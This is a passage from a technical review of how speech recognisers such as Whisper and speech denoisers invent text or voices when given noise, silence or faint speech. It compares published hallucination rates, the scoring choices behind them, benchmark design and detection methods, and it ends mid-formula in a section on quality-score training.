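Most recordings that people want to transcribe contain some speech, with wordless stretches around it. Barański and colleagues imitated this with 80 recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The recordings lasted ten seconds on average, and Whisper had transcribed all of them correctly. They added sounds before the speech, after it or on both sides. In one version the sound stopped while the person spoke, and in another it continued under the speech at a moderate level (an SNR of 9 dB). The combinations produced 416,000 recordings.

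These recordings contain real words, so the team could not treat all text as invented. They counted loops and phrases from a list of typical inventions that leaves out everyday expressions such as "thank you". The count therefore misses many inventions, including any sentence Whisper made up only once. It also picks up loops that repeat something the speaker did say.

Hallucinations were detected in 0.3% of the transcripts when one second of sound was added, 11.9% with 10 seconds, 27.8% with 20 and 44.5% with 30. When the sound also continued under the speech, the rate at 30 seconds was similar, at 46.1%. The hallucinations therefore came mainly from the added stretch, not from noise making the words harder to hear.

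This time there was no dip at ten seconds, possibly because of the recording's total length. Ten seconds of speech plus 30 seconds of noise exceed Whisper's 30-second window, so the software processes the recording in several pieces, one of which may contain no speech. Whisper also applies extra rules to recordings processed this way, and the team suspects these rules are part of the cause.

Adding pure silence led to hallucinations nearly as often as adding sounds. The team detected them in 17.1% of the 960 recordings with added silence, compared with 21.1% of those with added sounds. Silence produced phrases from the list more often (67.5% of detected cases, compared with 21.6% for sounds) and loops less often (34.1%, compared with 80.3%). Long pauses can thus be enough to make Whisper invent text for a speaker it otherwise transcribes perfectly, which fits the higher rates that Koenecke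 and colleagues found among people with aphasia who paused for longer.

### Whisper compared with a CTC recogniser

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, ran two recognisers on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noise, each up to four seconds long. Whisper large-v3 wrote something for all but two or three of the clips (99.97%). NVIDIA's Conformer-CTC-Large wrote something for 13.52%.

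The figures of 99.97% and 40.3% for Whisper large-v3 can both be correct, because Wang's team counted even a full stop as text and the two teams ran the model differently. *AURA* (2026) reports 98.00% for the same model on UrbanSound8K and 89.18% after a standard clean-up of the text.

In Wang's test on UrbanSound8K, Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the clips as "so", and only 8.5% of its transcripts were longer than five tokens. Barański's test included those clips and others, yet Whisper wrote "so" only about 4,600 times, compared with about 4,800 in Wang's test. How a team runs Whisper therefore affects both how often it invents text and which phrase it tends to write.

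The CTC model's lower rate may be due to its blank label, which is the correct output for a noise such as a jackhammer and which the model is trained to output in every example. The model also labels each frame independently, so if it mistakes a squeak for a letter, it is likely to produce only a fragment.

Conformer-CTC-Large produces an empty transcript only if it labels every frame as blank. It outputs a label every 40 milliseconds, or 100 labels for a four-second clip. If errors in different frames were independent, mislabelling an average of one frame in 700 would put text on 13.5% of the clips. Real errors cluster, so this is only a rough guide to how reliably the model has to choose the blank.

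Wang's comparison cannot prove that the design is responsible, because the two models were also trained on different data. According to *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, NVIDIA trained Conformer-CTC-Large on collections such as LibriSpeech (audiobooks), Switchboard (telephone conversations) and VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches). Transcripts of this kind are unlikely to contain "thanks for watching", and even less likely to pair it with music. The CTC model is also less than a tenth of Whisper's size and handles only English. A CTC model trained on Whisper's data might write much more.

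### Separating design from training data

Designs can be compared better when they are trained on the same recordings. In *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Battenberg, Chen and colleagues (2017) at Baidu used about 10,000 hours of speech to train a CTC model, a transducer and an encoder–decoder model with attention. Attention lets the decoder draw on any part of the recording for each token, and Whisper's decoder also uses it. For one silent clip, the CTC model and the transducer correctly returned nothing, while the attention model wrote "i want to get to get to get to" and continued in the same way.

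The team's explanation is that a CTC model and a transducer go through the audio once, from beginning to end, while an attention decoder can return to the same stretch repeatedly and may never stop. They found that their attention model tended to do this on noisy recordings, where it wrote text as a language model would. But the silent clip is a single example, which they chose to illustrate an error.

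Three years later, Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020) at Amazon could not reproduce this result in *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*. They tried digital silence and white noise on their own attention model, trained only on LibriSpeech, and did not get garbled text. This suggests that attention alone does not make a recogniser write nonsense when given silence, though they tested only two artificial sounds.

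The same model did fail on real speech. The group gave it 39,323 short excerpts from British conversations, recorded by volunteers on portable tape machines in the early 1990s. For 170 of them it produced at least 200 characters, mostly by looping. It transcribed one 13-second recording largely as "hu" repeated many times. When the group plotted which part of that recording the decoder was using, they saw it repeatedly pass over the same stretch near the end.

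A second attention model, from another research group, produced such overlong transcripts for 95 of the excerpts, and a CTC model did so for 34. An older hybrid system, which pairs a neural network with a statistical model and processes audio frame by frame, produced none. All four models were trained on LibriSpeech. The ranking supports Battenberg's explanation, but the 34 cases show that CTC models can fail this way too. Those cases may be partly due to the separate language model that the group used with the CTC model.

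NVIDIA's Canary wrote about a quarter less text for music and noise after its developers added 300 hours of audio without speech to its training data, with no change to its design. Like Whisper, Canary is an encoder–decoder model with attention. *Less is More* (Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues, 2024) reports how many characters per minute each model wrote over 48 hours of music and noise. Whisper large-v3 wrote 114.8, while Canary wrote 95.6 without the added audio and 70.8 with it. Some of the music includes singing, so not every character was invented, but all the models transcribed the same recordings.

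Larger or newer versions of Whisper are not reliably better. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small version invented text for 72.6% of clips without speech and large-v3 for 86.9%. Zolkepli found some improvement between large versions on everyday sounds, with large-v2 writing words for 98.8% of the clips and large-v3 for 89.9%. The turbo version, whose decoder has 4 layers instead of 32, did only slightly better, writing words for 80.7% of the same clips.

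### Other recognisers and services in 2026

Newer recognisers still write text for noise, as the test of Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR showed. Fewer results are available for commercial services. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, gave ten clips of silence and background noise to several Whisper set-ups. Whisper-1, OpenAI's online service, wrote text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." Large-v3, run on the team's own server, wrote a full stop or "so" for six. OpenAI's streaming version of Whisper wrote nothing for any of them. Two services with "Whisper" in their names can therefore behave in opposite ways, though ten clips are too few to estimate a rate and OpenAI does not disclose which version of Whisper each service uses.

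Other recognisers have stock phrases too. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) compared seven recognisers on recordings of companies' earnings calls. Four were versions of Whisper, two were versions of Canary, and one was Parakeet-TDT, an NVIDIA transducer. Annotators listened to 3,611 excerpts and marked any text that did not correspond to a sound in the recording. Thirteen words and phrases, including "thank you", "okay" and "you", appeared in the invented text of all seven models. On average, a model's ten most common inventions made up 55% of its total, and for Parakeet the figure was 83%.

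The team chose excerpts on which the recognisers disagreed and left out any without speech, so their results are weak evidence of how often these models would write words when given pure noise, but better evidence of which words they invent. The shared list also contains "question" and "ahead", which suit an earnings call, where an operator invites the next question and tells the caller to go ahead. The surrounding speech may therefore have influenced what the models invented.

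General audio models, which answer questions about a recording, sometimes produce the same phrases. In one example, *HalluAudio* (2026) asked what the speaker said in a clip without intelligible speech. MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal answered "and subscribe for more videos!" The question wrongly implied that somebody was speaking. But in *MECAT* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni also reported a voice saying "you" in a silent clip, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech.

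### Which prediction the phrases fit

Two stock phrases account for a third of the text that Whisper invents, which fits the finding by Kang, Setlur and colleagues that models drift towards a constant answer on unfamiliar input. The other general result about such input, Hein's theorem about growing confidence, does not predict the wording. Testing it would require the probabilities that Whisper gave to its texts, which Barański's team did not report.

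The fit is only partial, because a constant answer would be a single text. Whisper wrote nothing, or only punctuation, for most of the clips, but about 40,000 of its texts occurred only once, and together they made up another third of the cases. The animal words and the effect of clip length also show that Whisper distinguishes some wordless recordings from others. It may sort them into rough groups and have a separate best guess for each.

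Whisper's best guess could also come from either the whole training set or just the part that had text but no speech, like the mislabelled clips in the example of the 100 recordings. If it comes from the whole set, Whisper should begin with a common opening word, perhaps "so". "Thank you" could come from either source, but "subtitles by the Amara.org community" almost certainly comes from the clips without speech.

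## How invented text is scored, and why rates for one model differ

Published hallucination rates for Whisper large-v3 include 99.97%, 76.08%, 44.25% and 40.3%, and the two highest come from the same UrbanSound8K clips of city noise. All four are versions of one formula, which Wang and colleagues write as

Hallucination rate = number of transcripts longer than zero characters / number of clips

Every clip counts equally, so a single invented word, such as "so", counts as much as an invented paragraph. Before applying the formula, a team has to choose clips, make sure that nobody speaks in them, set up the recogniser and decide what counts as text, and each of these choices can change the result.

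### Choosing clips and settings

Most teams start with a collection of tagged sounds and remove every clip whose tags suggest a voice. Barański et al. and Aparin et al. both tried to remove speech, other human voices and music from FSD50K, a collection of about 51,000 labelled sounds, but Barański et al. discarded at least 29% of the clips and Aparin et al. discarded 7%. The lighter filter lowered large-v3's rate on the test clips only slightly, from 75.0% to 73.6%. Either stray voices contribute little to the rate, or this filter misses most of them.

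A voice activity detector can serve as a further check, but it makes mistakes too. Wang's team reports that Silero, a widely used detector, was right about only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a set of 2,000 environmental recordings. If a detector misses a faint voice, the test counts the recogniser's correct words as invented. If it mistakes a noise for speech, the test excludes a clip that the recogniser might also have mistaken for speech.

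The choice of clips can reverse the ranking of two models. By Aparin's count, Whisper small had a lower rate of invented text than large-v3 on UrbanSound8K (67.0% against 95.2%) but a higher rate on FSD50K (81.9% against 75.0%).

Rates also depend on the decoder's settings. A team can force one language or let Whisper choose. It can take the most probable token at each step or use beam search, which keeps several candidate texts. When Barański's team added sounds to recordings of speech, increasing the number of candidates from one to three raised the share of detected hallucinations from 19.5% to 28.0%. OpenAI's software also retries a passage, choosing tokens more randomly, if the first text looks poor, and discards text from segments that seem to hold no speech. Other software may do neither. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, has no setting for the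 no-speech threshold or for the minimum probability of the text.

### Tracing the gaps

The table below compares tests of large-v3. One comes from *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), in which the company AssemblyAI compared its own recogniser with Whisper. Another comes from *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, a paper on editing the decoder's internal signals; the table shows its results for the unedited model.

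| Test | Clips | What counted | Text discarded first | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | any text | none mentioned | 99.97% |
| *AURA* | UrbanSound8K | any text | none mentioned | 98.00% |
| *AURA* | UrbanSound8K | text left after clean-up | none mentioned | 89.18% |
| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | any clip not rejected | high no-speech probability and improbable text | 95.2% |
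| Projection paper | UrbanSound8K | any text | no-speech probability above 0.6 | 76.08% |
| Projection paper | ESC-50 | any text | no-speech probability above 0.6 | 44.25% |
| Barański and colleagues | mixed set | letters or numbers | OpenAI's default rule | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | FSD50K, voice-free | any text; words | none mentioned | 100%; 89.9% |
| *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* | AudioSet, 200 clips | any text; ten or more characters | none mentioned | 100%; 35% |

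*AURA* shows the effect of punctuation directly by scoring the same transcripts before and after cleaning up the text. The clean-up lowered the rate by 8.8 percentage points, or about 770 clips. Most of these transcripts presumably held only a full stop. The clean-up program, OpenAI's normaliser for English, also deletes hesitations such as "uh" and "um". Barański's team used a more basic version that keeps them, so two rates "after clean-up" may still count different things.

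In Zolkepli's results, counting punctuation as text raises the rate more for some sounds than for others. Large-v3 wrote something for all 1,810 clips without speech, but it wrote words for only 61.9% of the near-silent clips, compared with 97.0% of the music and 89.9% of the other sounds. Counting a full stop as text therefore adds 38 percentage points for near-silence and 3 for music. There were only 42 near-silent clips, so each one changes their rate by 2.4 points.

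The no-speech threshold also affects the rate. In a test in the projection paper that changed only this threshold, large-v3's rate on UrbanSound8K was 89.50% at 0.9, 76.08% at the standard 0.6 and 72.55% at 0.5.

Aparin's team used the standard threshold too, but arrived at 95.2%. The likely cause is the other half of OpenAI's rule, which also requires the text to be improbable before discarding it. Aparin's team turned this rule into a count, without looking at the text itself. A clip counts as a hallucination if

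p < 0.6 or l > −1

where p is the no-speech probability and l is the average log-probability. Text that Whisper is confident about therefore survives even when p is high. The procedure printed in the projection paper discards text on the no-speech probability alone, so it should reject more clips.

Whisper small's rates on UrbanSound8K, 67.0% in Aparin's test and 12.33% in the projection paper, fit this explanation. If both teams obtained the same probabilities, the small model rated more than half of the clips as probably containing no speech but also assigned a high probability to the text it produced for them. This is an inference, because neither team ran both rules. The projection paper's experiments also used OpenAI's official software, which normally applies the full rule, so they may not have followed the printed procedure exactly.

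Software is another inferred cause. The *AURA* team ran Whisper through Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face, and Wang's team downloaded the model from the same company. Neither team mentions discarding any text. If they kept it all, that would explain why their rates are the highest for these clips. Neither paper explains the remaining gap between 99.97% and 98.00%, which is about 170 clips.

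In the projection paper, the rates for ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K differ by 32 points. The model and the rules were the same, so the difference must come from the clips. Little of it is due to chance, since the ESC-50 rate was 44.25% on 800 clips and 41.9% on another 1,200 from the same collection. It is unknown which property of the clips matters.

Barański's 40.3% was measured differently from the other rates in several ways. The team used OpenAI's software with its default rule, forced English, ignored punctuation and tested mostly ten-second clips, whereas UrbanSound8K clips last four seconds at most. The team's experiment showed that clip length alone can change the rate a lot, but how much it contributes here is a guess. None of these teams ran the same clips with and without a forced language, so it is unknown whether that setting raises or lowers the rate, or by how much.

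Someone running large-v3 on short clips of city noise through Hugging Face's library can reasonably expect invented words in about 90% of clips. The 40.3% rate is a better guide for OpenAI's software and longer, more varied sounds.

### A figure printed for two models

The projection paper gives a rate of 21.35% on FSD50K for both Whisper small and Whisper large-v3. For both rates to be correct, each model must have written text for exactly 1,841 of the 8,621 clips. That is possible but unlikely, since their rates differ by 21 percentage points on ESC-50 and 64 on UrbanSound8K. One of the two figures may be a copying error.

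The 21.35% rate listed for large-v3 on FSD50K at a threshold of 0.6 may be wrong. A higher threshold should let more text through, yet this rate is slightly below the 21.43% at 0.5, and the rate at 0.7 is 40.16%. A value of about 31% at 0.6 would make the rise smooth. However, removing common invented phrases lowered the rate to 18.11%, which supports the listed figure. The drop from 21.35% is about 3 points, in line with drops of 5.5 points on ESC-50 and 0.7 on UrbanSound8K, whereas a drop from 31% would be about 13 points.

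The paper's numbers therefore do not show which entry is wrong, if either is. Without clarification, the FSD50K figures cannot be used to compare the two models. The 31.31% average in the paper's abstract also includes both entries.

### Counting characters

NVIDIA's count of characters per minute, which Puvvada and colleagues used to compare Canary with Whisper, reflects both how often a recogniser invents text and how much it invents. The model card for NVIDIA's *Canary 180M Flash*, a smaller successor to Canary, gives 91.52 characters per minute on the same 48 hours of music and noise. English speech at 150 words per minute comes to roughly 900 characters per minute.

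This measure and the hallucination rate can rank two recognisers in opposite orders. Suppose both are tested on 100 one-minute clips. If the first writes "so" for every clip, it has a hallucination rate of 100% and writes 2 characters per minute. If the second writes nothing for 99 clips and a repeated phrase 5,000 characters long for the last, it has a rate of 1% and writes 50 characters per minute.

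AssemblyAI's test shows how strongly a few long outputs affect such averages. Whisper large-v3 and Canary-1B both wrote something for nearly every clip of noise, each with a median output of three characters. On clips from AudioSet, Whisper averaged 16 characters and Canary 5, but on another noise collection, Whisper averaged 7.6 and Canary 87. Ranking the models by average alone would give a different order for each collection.

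*Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* also gives the share of outputs with at least ten characters, which filters out stray punctuation and short words. "Thank you." meets this cut-off only if its full stop is counted. For recordings that contain speech, the paper counts how many times per hour five or more words in a row are wrong or added. This captures long inventions, but also long passages of speech that the recogniser transcribed wrongly.

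### Why the test also needs speech

A recogniser that never writes anything has a hallucination rate of zero. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they retrained large-v3's whole decoder on noise with empty transcripts. The retrained model wrote text for about one of the 8,732 UrbanSound8K clips, so it would rank first by hallucination rate alone, but its word error rate on LibriSpeech was 100%, the score for leaving out every word.

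Zolkepli therefore built a benchmark that tests both sides. Its core is 11,852 clips in eight groups, or "arms". Three arms contain silence, music and other sounds, for which the correct transcript is empty. The other five contain audiobook sentences, everyday Malaysian speech, phrases spoken alone, speech mixed with noise, and words or other units repeated an exact number of times.

The repetition arm penalises models for writing too many repetitions and for writing too few. In its worst 5% of clips, Whisper turbo wrote at least 18 times as many repetitions as the recording contained. A version of turbo retrained on Malay wrote at least 73 times as many in its worst 5%, but it also wrote nothing for 58.0% of the clips. Those omissions would have improved its score on a test that counted only extra repetitions.

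In another test set, a voice actually speaks Whisper's stock phrases. Zolkepli generated 6,267 clips in 83 languages with text-to-speech software. The models transcribed each clip alone, with digital silence before and after it, and with room tone before and after it. With room tone, large-v3's success rate fell only from 69.8% to 68.5%, while the Malay turbo model's fell from 41.1% to 35.4%.

Zolkepli also tests whether a model has kept its general ability, using 20 recordings in each of 58 languages. Because some of these languages do not put spaces between words, the test uses character error rate, which is like word error rate but counts errors in characters. The rate can exceed 100% when a model adds a lot of text.

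The table below shows results for the five models. The invented-words column pools the three arms without speech, and the last column gives the median over the 58 languages.

| Model | Invented words | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English audiobooks | Character error rate, typical language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 98% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 92% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
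| Whisper turbo | 86% | 68.0% | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 73% | 31.3% | 3.5% | 105% |
| Malay version of turbo | 17% | 41.1% | 10.6% | 126% |

Testing a model only in English can miss failures in other languages. The Malay version of large-v2, for example, matches large-v3 on English audiobooks but is useless in most of the other languages.

A small share of clips can also raise an average considerably. On everyday Malaysian speech, the Malay turbo model had a word error rate of 60.7%. Leaving out the roughly 1% of clips on which it looped reduced this to 33.9%.

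Zolkepli concludes from the five models that recognisers that write little over silence delete real speech, while accurate ones write text over silence. The correlation between inventing words and recovering spoken phrases is 0.63. With only five models, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two were unrelated. The models are also not independent, because the Malay versions started from two of the others.

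Models that invent less text do not always recover fewer spoken phrases. Among OpenAI's three models, large-v2 invents the most and recovers the fewest. The paper's abstract states that the quietest model recovers the fewest phrases, but in its results the Malay version of large-v2 recovers fewer. Both Malay models may do badly on these phrases because retraining weakened their ability in other languages, not because it made them quieter. The test also favours large-v3, because Zolkepli used that model to check the generated clips and discarded those it could not transcribe well enough.

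The case for testing both sides does not depend on this correlation. The nearly mute model that Wang's team produced is reason enough.

### How speech collections hide the failure

The problem rarely shows up in standard speech collections, which are cut to the parts where somebody talks. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of seven collections and kept a clip if the model repeated a token at least six times in a row or wrote words although the Silero detector found no speech. AudioSet, whose YouTube clips are not cut to speech, yielded 4,376 clips, or 54.70%. GigaSpeech, made up of podcasts and YouTube audio cut to speech, yielded 33, or 0.41%. Recordings of meetings yielded 2.94% and parliamentary speeches 0.05%.

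These yields are not hallucination rates. Many of the 8,000 clips contain speech, and for those only a loop could qualify, so the 54.70% is not comparable with Barański's 40.3%. Cutting may not explain the whole difference between AudioSet and GigaSpeech, because AudioSet covers all kinds of sound, while GigaSpeech is a collection of speech. A cleaner experiment would compare the same recordings with and without the wordless stretches.

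*AURA* comes closer to that with TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks. Of its 1,469 test segments, 314 have a blank transcript, and the usual scoring procedure discards them. Large-v3's word error rate was 3.8% on the segments with speech and 12.4% on all of them. The blank segments add no words to the denominator, so they account for about 70% of all the errors. Some of those errors may be real words that the transcript left out.

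### Clips collected because a model failed

Zolkepli combined the clips from this search with 3,607 earnings-call clips in which people had marked errors, and used part of the combined set to test models on real recordings. OpenAI's three models wrote words for almost all of the 4,421 clips in which the detector found no speech. For large-v3, the test could only confirm known failures, since the search had kept wordless clips because large-v3 wrote words for them.

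Choosing test clips because one model failed on them also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two recognisers each fail on 10 of 100 clips, and 2 clips cause both to fail. A researcher who tests both recognisers on only the first one's 10 failures will find failure rates of 100% and 20%, although the two are equally reliable across all 100 clips.

Zolkepli's data on looping show how the choice of clips can reverse a comparison between models. Turbo looped on only 17.2% of the clips collected because large-v3 had looped on them, which makes turbo look less prone to looping. On the recordings in 58 languages, which nobody had chosen for their failures, turbo looped about five times as often as large-v3 (4.7% of clips versus 0.9%).

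Such a pool remains a useful source of difficult examples, and a model that fails on it after retraining clearly still has a problem. But improvements on it are easy to overstate. If a model starts with a failure rate of 100%, any change to the model, even a random one, can only lower the rate or leave it the same. Measuring how much a remedy helps requires clips chosen without looking at the model's output.

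## What denoisers return for noise, music and animal sounds

A recogniser's errors on recordings without speech are easy to count, because any text it writes is an error. A denoiser returns a sound for every input, so somebody has to listen to that sound or measure it to find out whether the denoiser removed the original sound, let it through with damage, or turned it into something like a voice.

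*High-Fidelity Noise Reduction with Differentiable Signal Processing* (Steinmetz, Walther and Reiss, 2023) reports that the speech denoisers of the time often removed instruments from music, and could also change the pitch of a singer's voice or turn an instrument into pseudo-speech. The researchers attribute this to the models having learned only to extract or generate speech. They put audio examples online but did not count how often each outcome occurred.

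### Evidence for each outcome

Denoisers can remove human sounds that are not speech, as well as background noise. Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, noticed that some of the clean recordings in their test contained breathing sounds, which their denoisers removed from the noisy versions.

Damage is easiest to measure on speech, where a recogniser's errors can be counted. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025), de Groot, Patel and colleagues denoised recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder that weakens control of the muscles used in speaking. On the sentences in one collection, the recogniser Whisper turbo got 22.7% of the characters wrong before denoising and 40.9% after denoising with SGMSE, a diffusion model. Yet in a listening test on single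 words, people generally rated the denoised versions higher in quality. Noisereduce, an older kind of program without a neural network, raised the error rate almost as much, to 38.2%. Such a program has not learned to generate speech, so much of the damage probably came from removing faint parts of the original.

Researchers have reported invented voices in the output of several diffusion models and one denoiser of a different kind. De Groot's team notes that SGMSE can add breathing and vocal sounds in difficult conditions. *Are These Even Words?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2025) mentions generative models that fill silent stretches with gasps, sighs or speech-like sounds. In an experiment by Close and colleagues, the denoiser that was not a diffusion model added a speech-like sound to the first half second of its output, where nobody was speaking.

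The way a denoiser builds its output limits what it can produce. Many denoisers compute a grid of numbers, called a mask, and multiply the input's spectrogram by it. A mask leaves digital silence silent, because any number times zero is zero. But broadband noise contains some energy at every frequency, so a mask can weaken parts of it and leave a voice-like pattern. The denoiser in the experiment by Close's team used masks. Other denoisers synthesise a new waveform, so they could in principle produce a voice even from digital silence.

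### Extending a denoiser to music

Steinmetz's team found that speech denoisers can learn to handle music if they are trained to remove only steady noise, such as tape hiss or amplifier hum. Models also trained to remove changing noises added more unwanted sounds of their own. Steady noise is probably easier to separate from music because its spectrum stays much the same from one second to the next, while music's changes. But a changing noise such as a knock on a door sounds a lot like a drum. To remove the knock and keep the drum, a model needs information about what the user wants, which may not be in the recording.

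The team also built a denoiser that splits the recording into frequency bands and turns down each band whenever its level falls below a threshold. A neural network sets the thresholds and a few other controls, such as how quickly the volume changes, but does not process the sound itself. The researchers limited the range of these controls so that a bad setting could not do too much harm. In a listening test, this system did as well as large neural denoisers with about a tenth of the computation or less. It stores no information about how vowels sound, but it can still muffle a quiet instrument. It also leaves most coughs and slamming doors in the recording.

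### Why training seldom teaches silence

A developer who wants a speech denoiser to return silence for a washing machine could add recordings of washing machines to the training data, with silence as the target. A common score gets in the way. The scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR) measures how much of a denoiser's output is a copy of the clean speech:

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀(‖αx‖² / ‖x̂ − αx‖²), where α = ⟨x̂, x⟩ / ‖x‖²

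Here x is the clean speech and x̂ is the output. Double bars with a square stand for energy, the sum of the squared readings, and ⟨x̂, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching readings. The number α scales the clean speech to fit the output as closely as possible, and whatever remains after subtracting the scaled speech from the output counts as distortion. If the scaled speech has four times as much energy as the distortion, the SI-SDR is about 6 dB. Turning the output's volume up or down does not change the SI-SDR.

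If the target is silent, every reading in x is zero. The formula for α then becomes zero divided by zero, and the score is undefined. Programmers often prevent such errors by adding a tiny constant ε to the energies. With ε added above and below the line in both fractions, the score for a silent target becomes

10 log₁₀(ε / (‖x̂‖² + ε))

This rewards quieter output, but the score depends on ε. For an output with an energy of 1, the score is −80 dB if ε is 10⁻⁸ and −40 dB if it is 10⁻⁴. A good and a mediocre denoiser may differ by only a few decibels on real speech, so a handful of silent targets could dominate training. A developer can avoid the problem by scoring the wordless examples differently, for instance by the energy left in the output. Ordinary squared error also works, because for a silent target it is ‖x̂‖², which is lowest when the output is silent.

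The same gap affects the choice of model. Shetu and colleagues saved versions of each network during training and kept the one that scored best on SI-SDR and on PESQ, a measure of speech quality that also compares the output with a clean recording. Neither measure covers clips without speech, so a version that produced babble from pure noise would not have scored any lower for it.

Target-speaker extraction runs into this problem more often. The model receives a recording of several people and a sample of one person's voice, and should return only that person's speech. If that person is not in the recording, the right output is silence even though others are talking, and SI-SDR is again undefined. A model never trained on silent targets may return the voice most similar to the sample. The listener would then hear real words from the wrong person, which is harder to notice than babble.

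### Speech buried in noise

Shetu's team compared discriminative and generative denoisers and tested for invented speech on clips in which the noise was at least as strong as the speech. They measured word error rate and phoneme similarity. Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish words, such as the "b" and "p" in "bat" and "pat". A program computes the similarity by converting the denoiser's output and the clean recording into phonemes and counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other.

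| Audio | WER, −7 to −4 dB | WER, −3 to 0 dB | Phoneme similarity, −7 to −4 dB | Phoneme similarity, −3 to 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 89% | 39% | 55% | 69% |
| Three adversarial denoisers | 39–43% | 26–31% | 84–85% | 91–92% |
| Three diffusion-type denoisers | 43–62% | 32–39% | 81–82% | 89–90% |

Shetu's team concludes that the models produced little false speech at these noise levels. The gains in phoneme similarity support this, but in the milder noise range, the output of two of the three diffusion-type models had the same word error rate as the untreated recording, so those models either recovered no words or lost as many as they recovered.

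Below about −7 dB the scores fell sharply. The team also saw energy in the spectrograms of the generative models' outputs that was absent from the clean speech, but the paper does not quantify it. The researchers' explanation is that the models depend heavily on the noisy recording and start to add sound that was not in the speech once the noise hides almost all of it. This agrees with the two-value example of clean speech, in which a generative denoiser returned a full-strength guess when the input gave it almost no information. But the table has no discriminative models, so this part of the study cannot show whether generative models add more such sound than discriminative ones.

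The study also compares training on heavy noise with training on milder noise. On clips between −11 and −8 dB, SGMSE+, a diffusion model, improved the SI-SDR by 12.4 dB after training on heavy noise but by only 7.6 dB after training on milder noise. Training on milder noise reduced the improvement by 1.5 to 2.1 dB for the other three diffusion-type models, and by about 1 dB for NCSN++, whether it was trained discriminatively or adversarially. Of the generative models, therefore, only SGMSE+ did much worse at unfamiliar noise levels. The paper prints identical figures for a second discriminative network after training on heavy and on milder noise, probably because of a copying error, so only NCSN++ represents discriminative models in this comparison.

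Even at −15 dB, each of these clips contains a voice, which the denoiser should return. The results suggest that generative denoisers would invent sounds when given pure noise, but a model might detect the absence of speech more easily than it recovers a faint voice. The direct test is to give a denoiser recordings of noise alone and measure how much sound it returns and how often a voice activity detector finds speech in the output. Adversarial noise, which is designed to make a particular model fail, is a separate problem.

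### Detecting speech that a denoiser invented

Word error rate and phoneme similarity are both undefined if nobody spoke. A tester could instead transcribe the denoised audio and count any text as speech the denoiser added, but the recogniser may have produced that text itself. If Whisper outputs "thank you", the denoiser may have produced a voice or only a faint hiss. A recogniser that rarely outputs text for noise, such as the CTC model in Wang's comparison, would be safer. Running it on the untreated noise as well would show how much text comes from the recogniser itself.

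De Oliveira's 2025 paper tests a way to find invented speech without any reference. The idea is that speech sounds in a real sentence follow one another in predictable ways, and those in gibberish do not. A speech language model divides audio into short units and predicts each unit from the ones before it. The gibberishness score is the average surprise:

−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of units, and p is the probability the model gave to the unit that followed. The team also tried a two-step version, in which a recogniser transcribes the audio and the language model GPT-2 scores the text.

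The test material came from a diffusion model that normally produces speech from silent video of a person's lips. Run without the video, it produced clear, natural-sounding speech with no meaning. TWIST, one of the speech language models, and the two-step method were the best at distinguishing this gibberish from real talks. In a separate test, ten people transcribed speech that several systems had generated from lip movements. The two-step score's correlation with the listeners' word error rate was 0.59 using QuartzNet, a small and fairly weak recogniser, and 0.50 using the much stronger Parakeet. A strong recogniser tends to turn odd sounds into sensible text, which makes the problem harder to detect with GPT-2.

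A gibberishness score doesn't penalize invented speech that makes sense. If a denoiser turned the sound of a fan into a clear "thanks for watching", the score would be good because the phrase is ordinary English.

*ARTIFREE* (Chhaglani, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the randomness of diffusion models. Its detector denoises the same recording several times with different random numbers. A speech model, wav2vec 2.0, converts each result into a list of vectors, and the detector measures how much the vectors for the same moment differ between runs. The runs should agree except where the recording doesn't determine the speech and the denoiser fills it in. In the paper's example, the word "culpable" came out correctly in some runs, while in others a speech recogniser transcribed it as "phelpoval", "pulpable" or "copovel".

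With a suitable threshold, the detector classified every test file correctly, even with only three runs. But the researchers had picked by ear the files with the most obvious errors, and they adjusted the threshold to the number of runs, so accuracy on ordinary recordings is probably lower. They also used the vectors to choose the run that agreed most with the others. With five runs, this reduced the word error rate on the difficult files to 36.8%, compared with 43.8% for an average single run and 51.3% for the noisy recordings. Running the model several times takes more computation, but cutting each run from 30 diffusion steps to 10 roughly offset the extra computation for three runs.

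The method assumes that invented sounds vary between runs on the same input. It would miss a denoiser that adds the same sound every time, and it cannot be applied directly to a discriminative model, whose output is the same on every run.

### Quality scores that reward an invented voice

Close's team produced a denoiser of exactly that consistent kind. They started from a predictor, a network that had learned from people's ratings how good a speech recording sounds. It needs no clean recording for comparison, so a developer can use it to train a denoiser on real noisy recordings. The predictor takes its input from Whisper's encoder and gives a score of up to 1. The researchers trained the denoiser with a mixture of two losses:

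L = αL_spec + (1 − α)(1 − D(x̂))²

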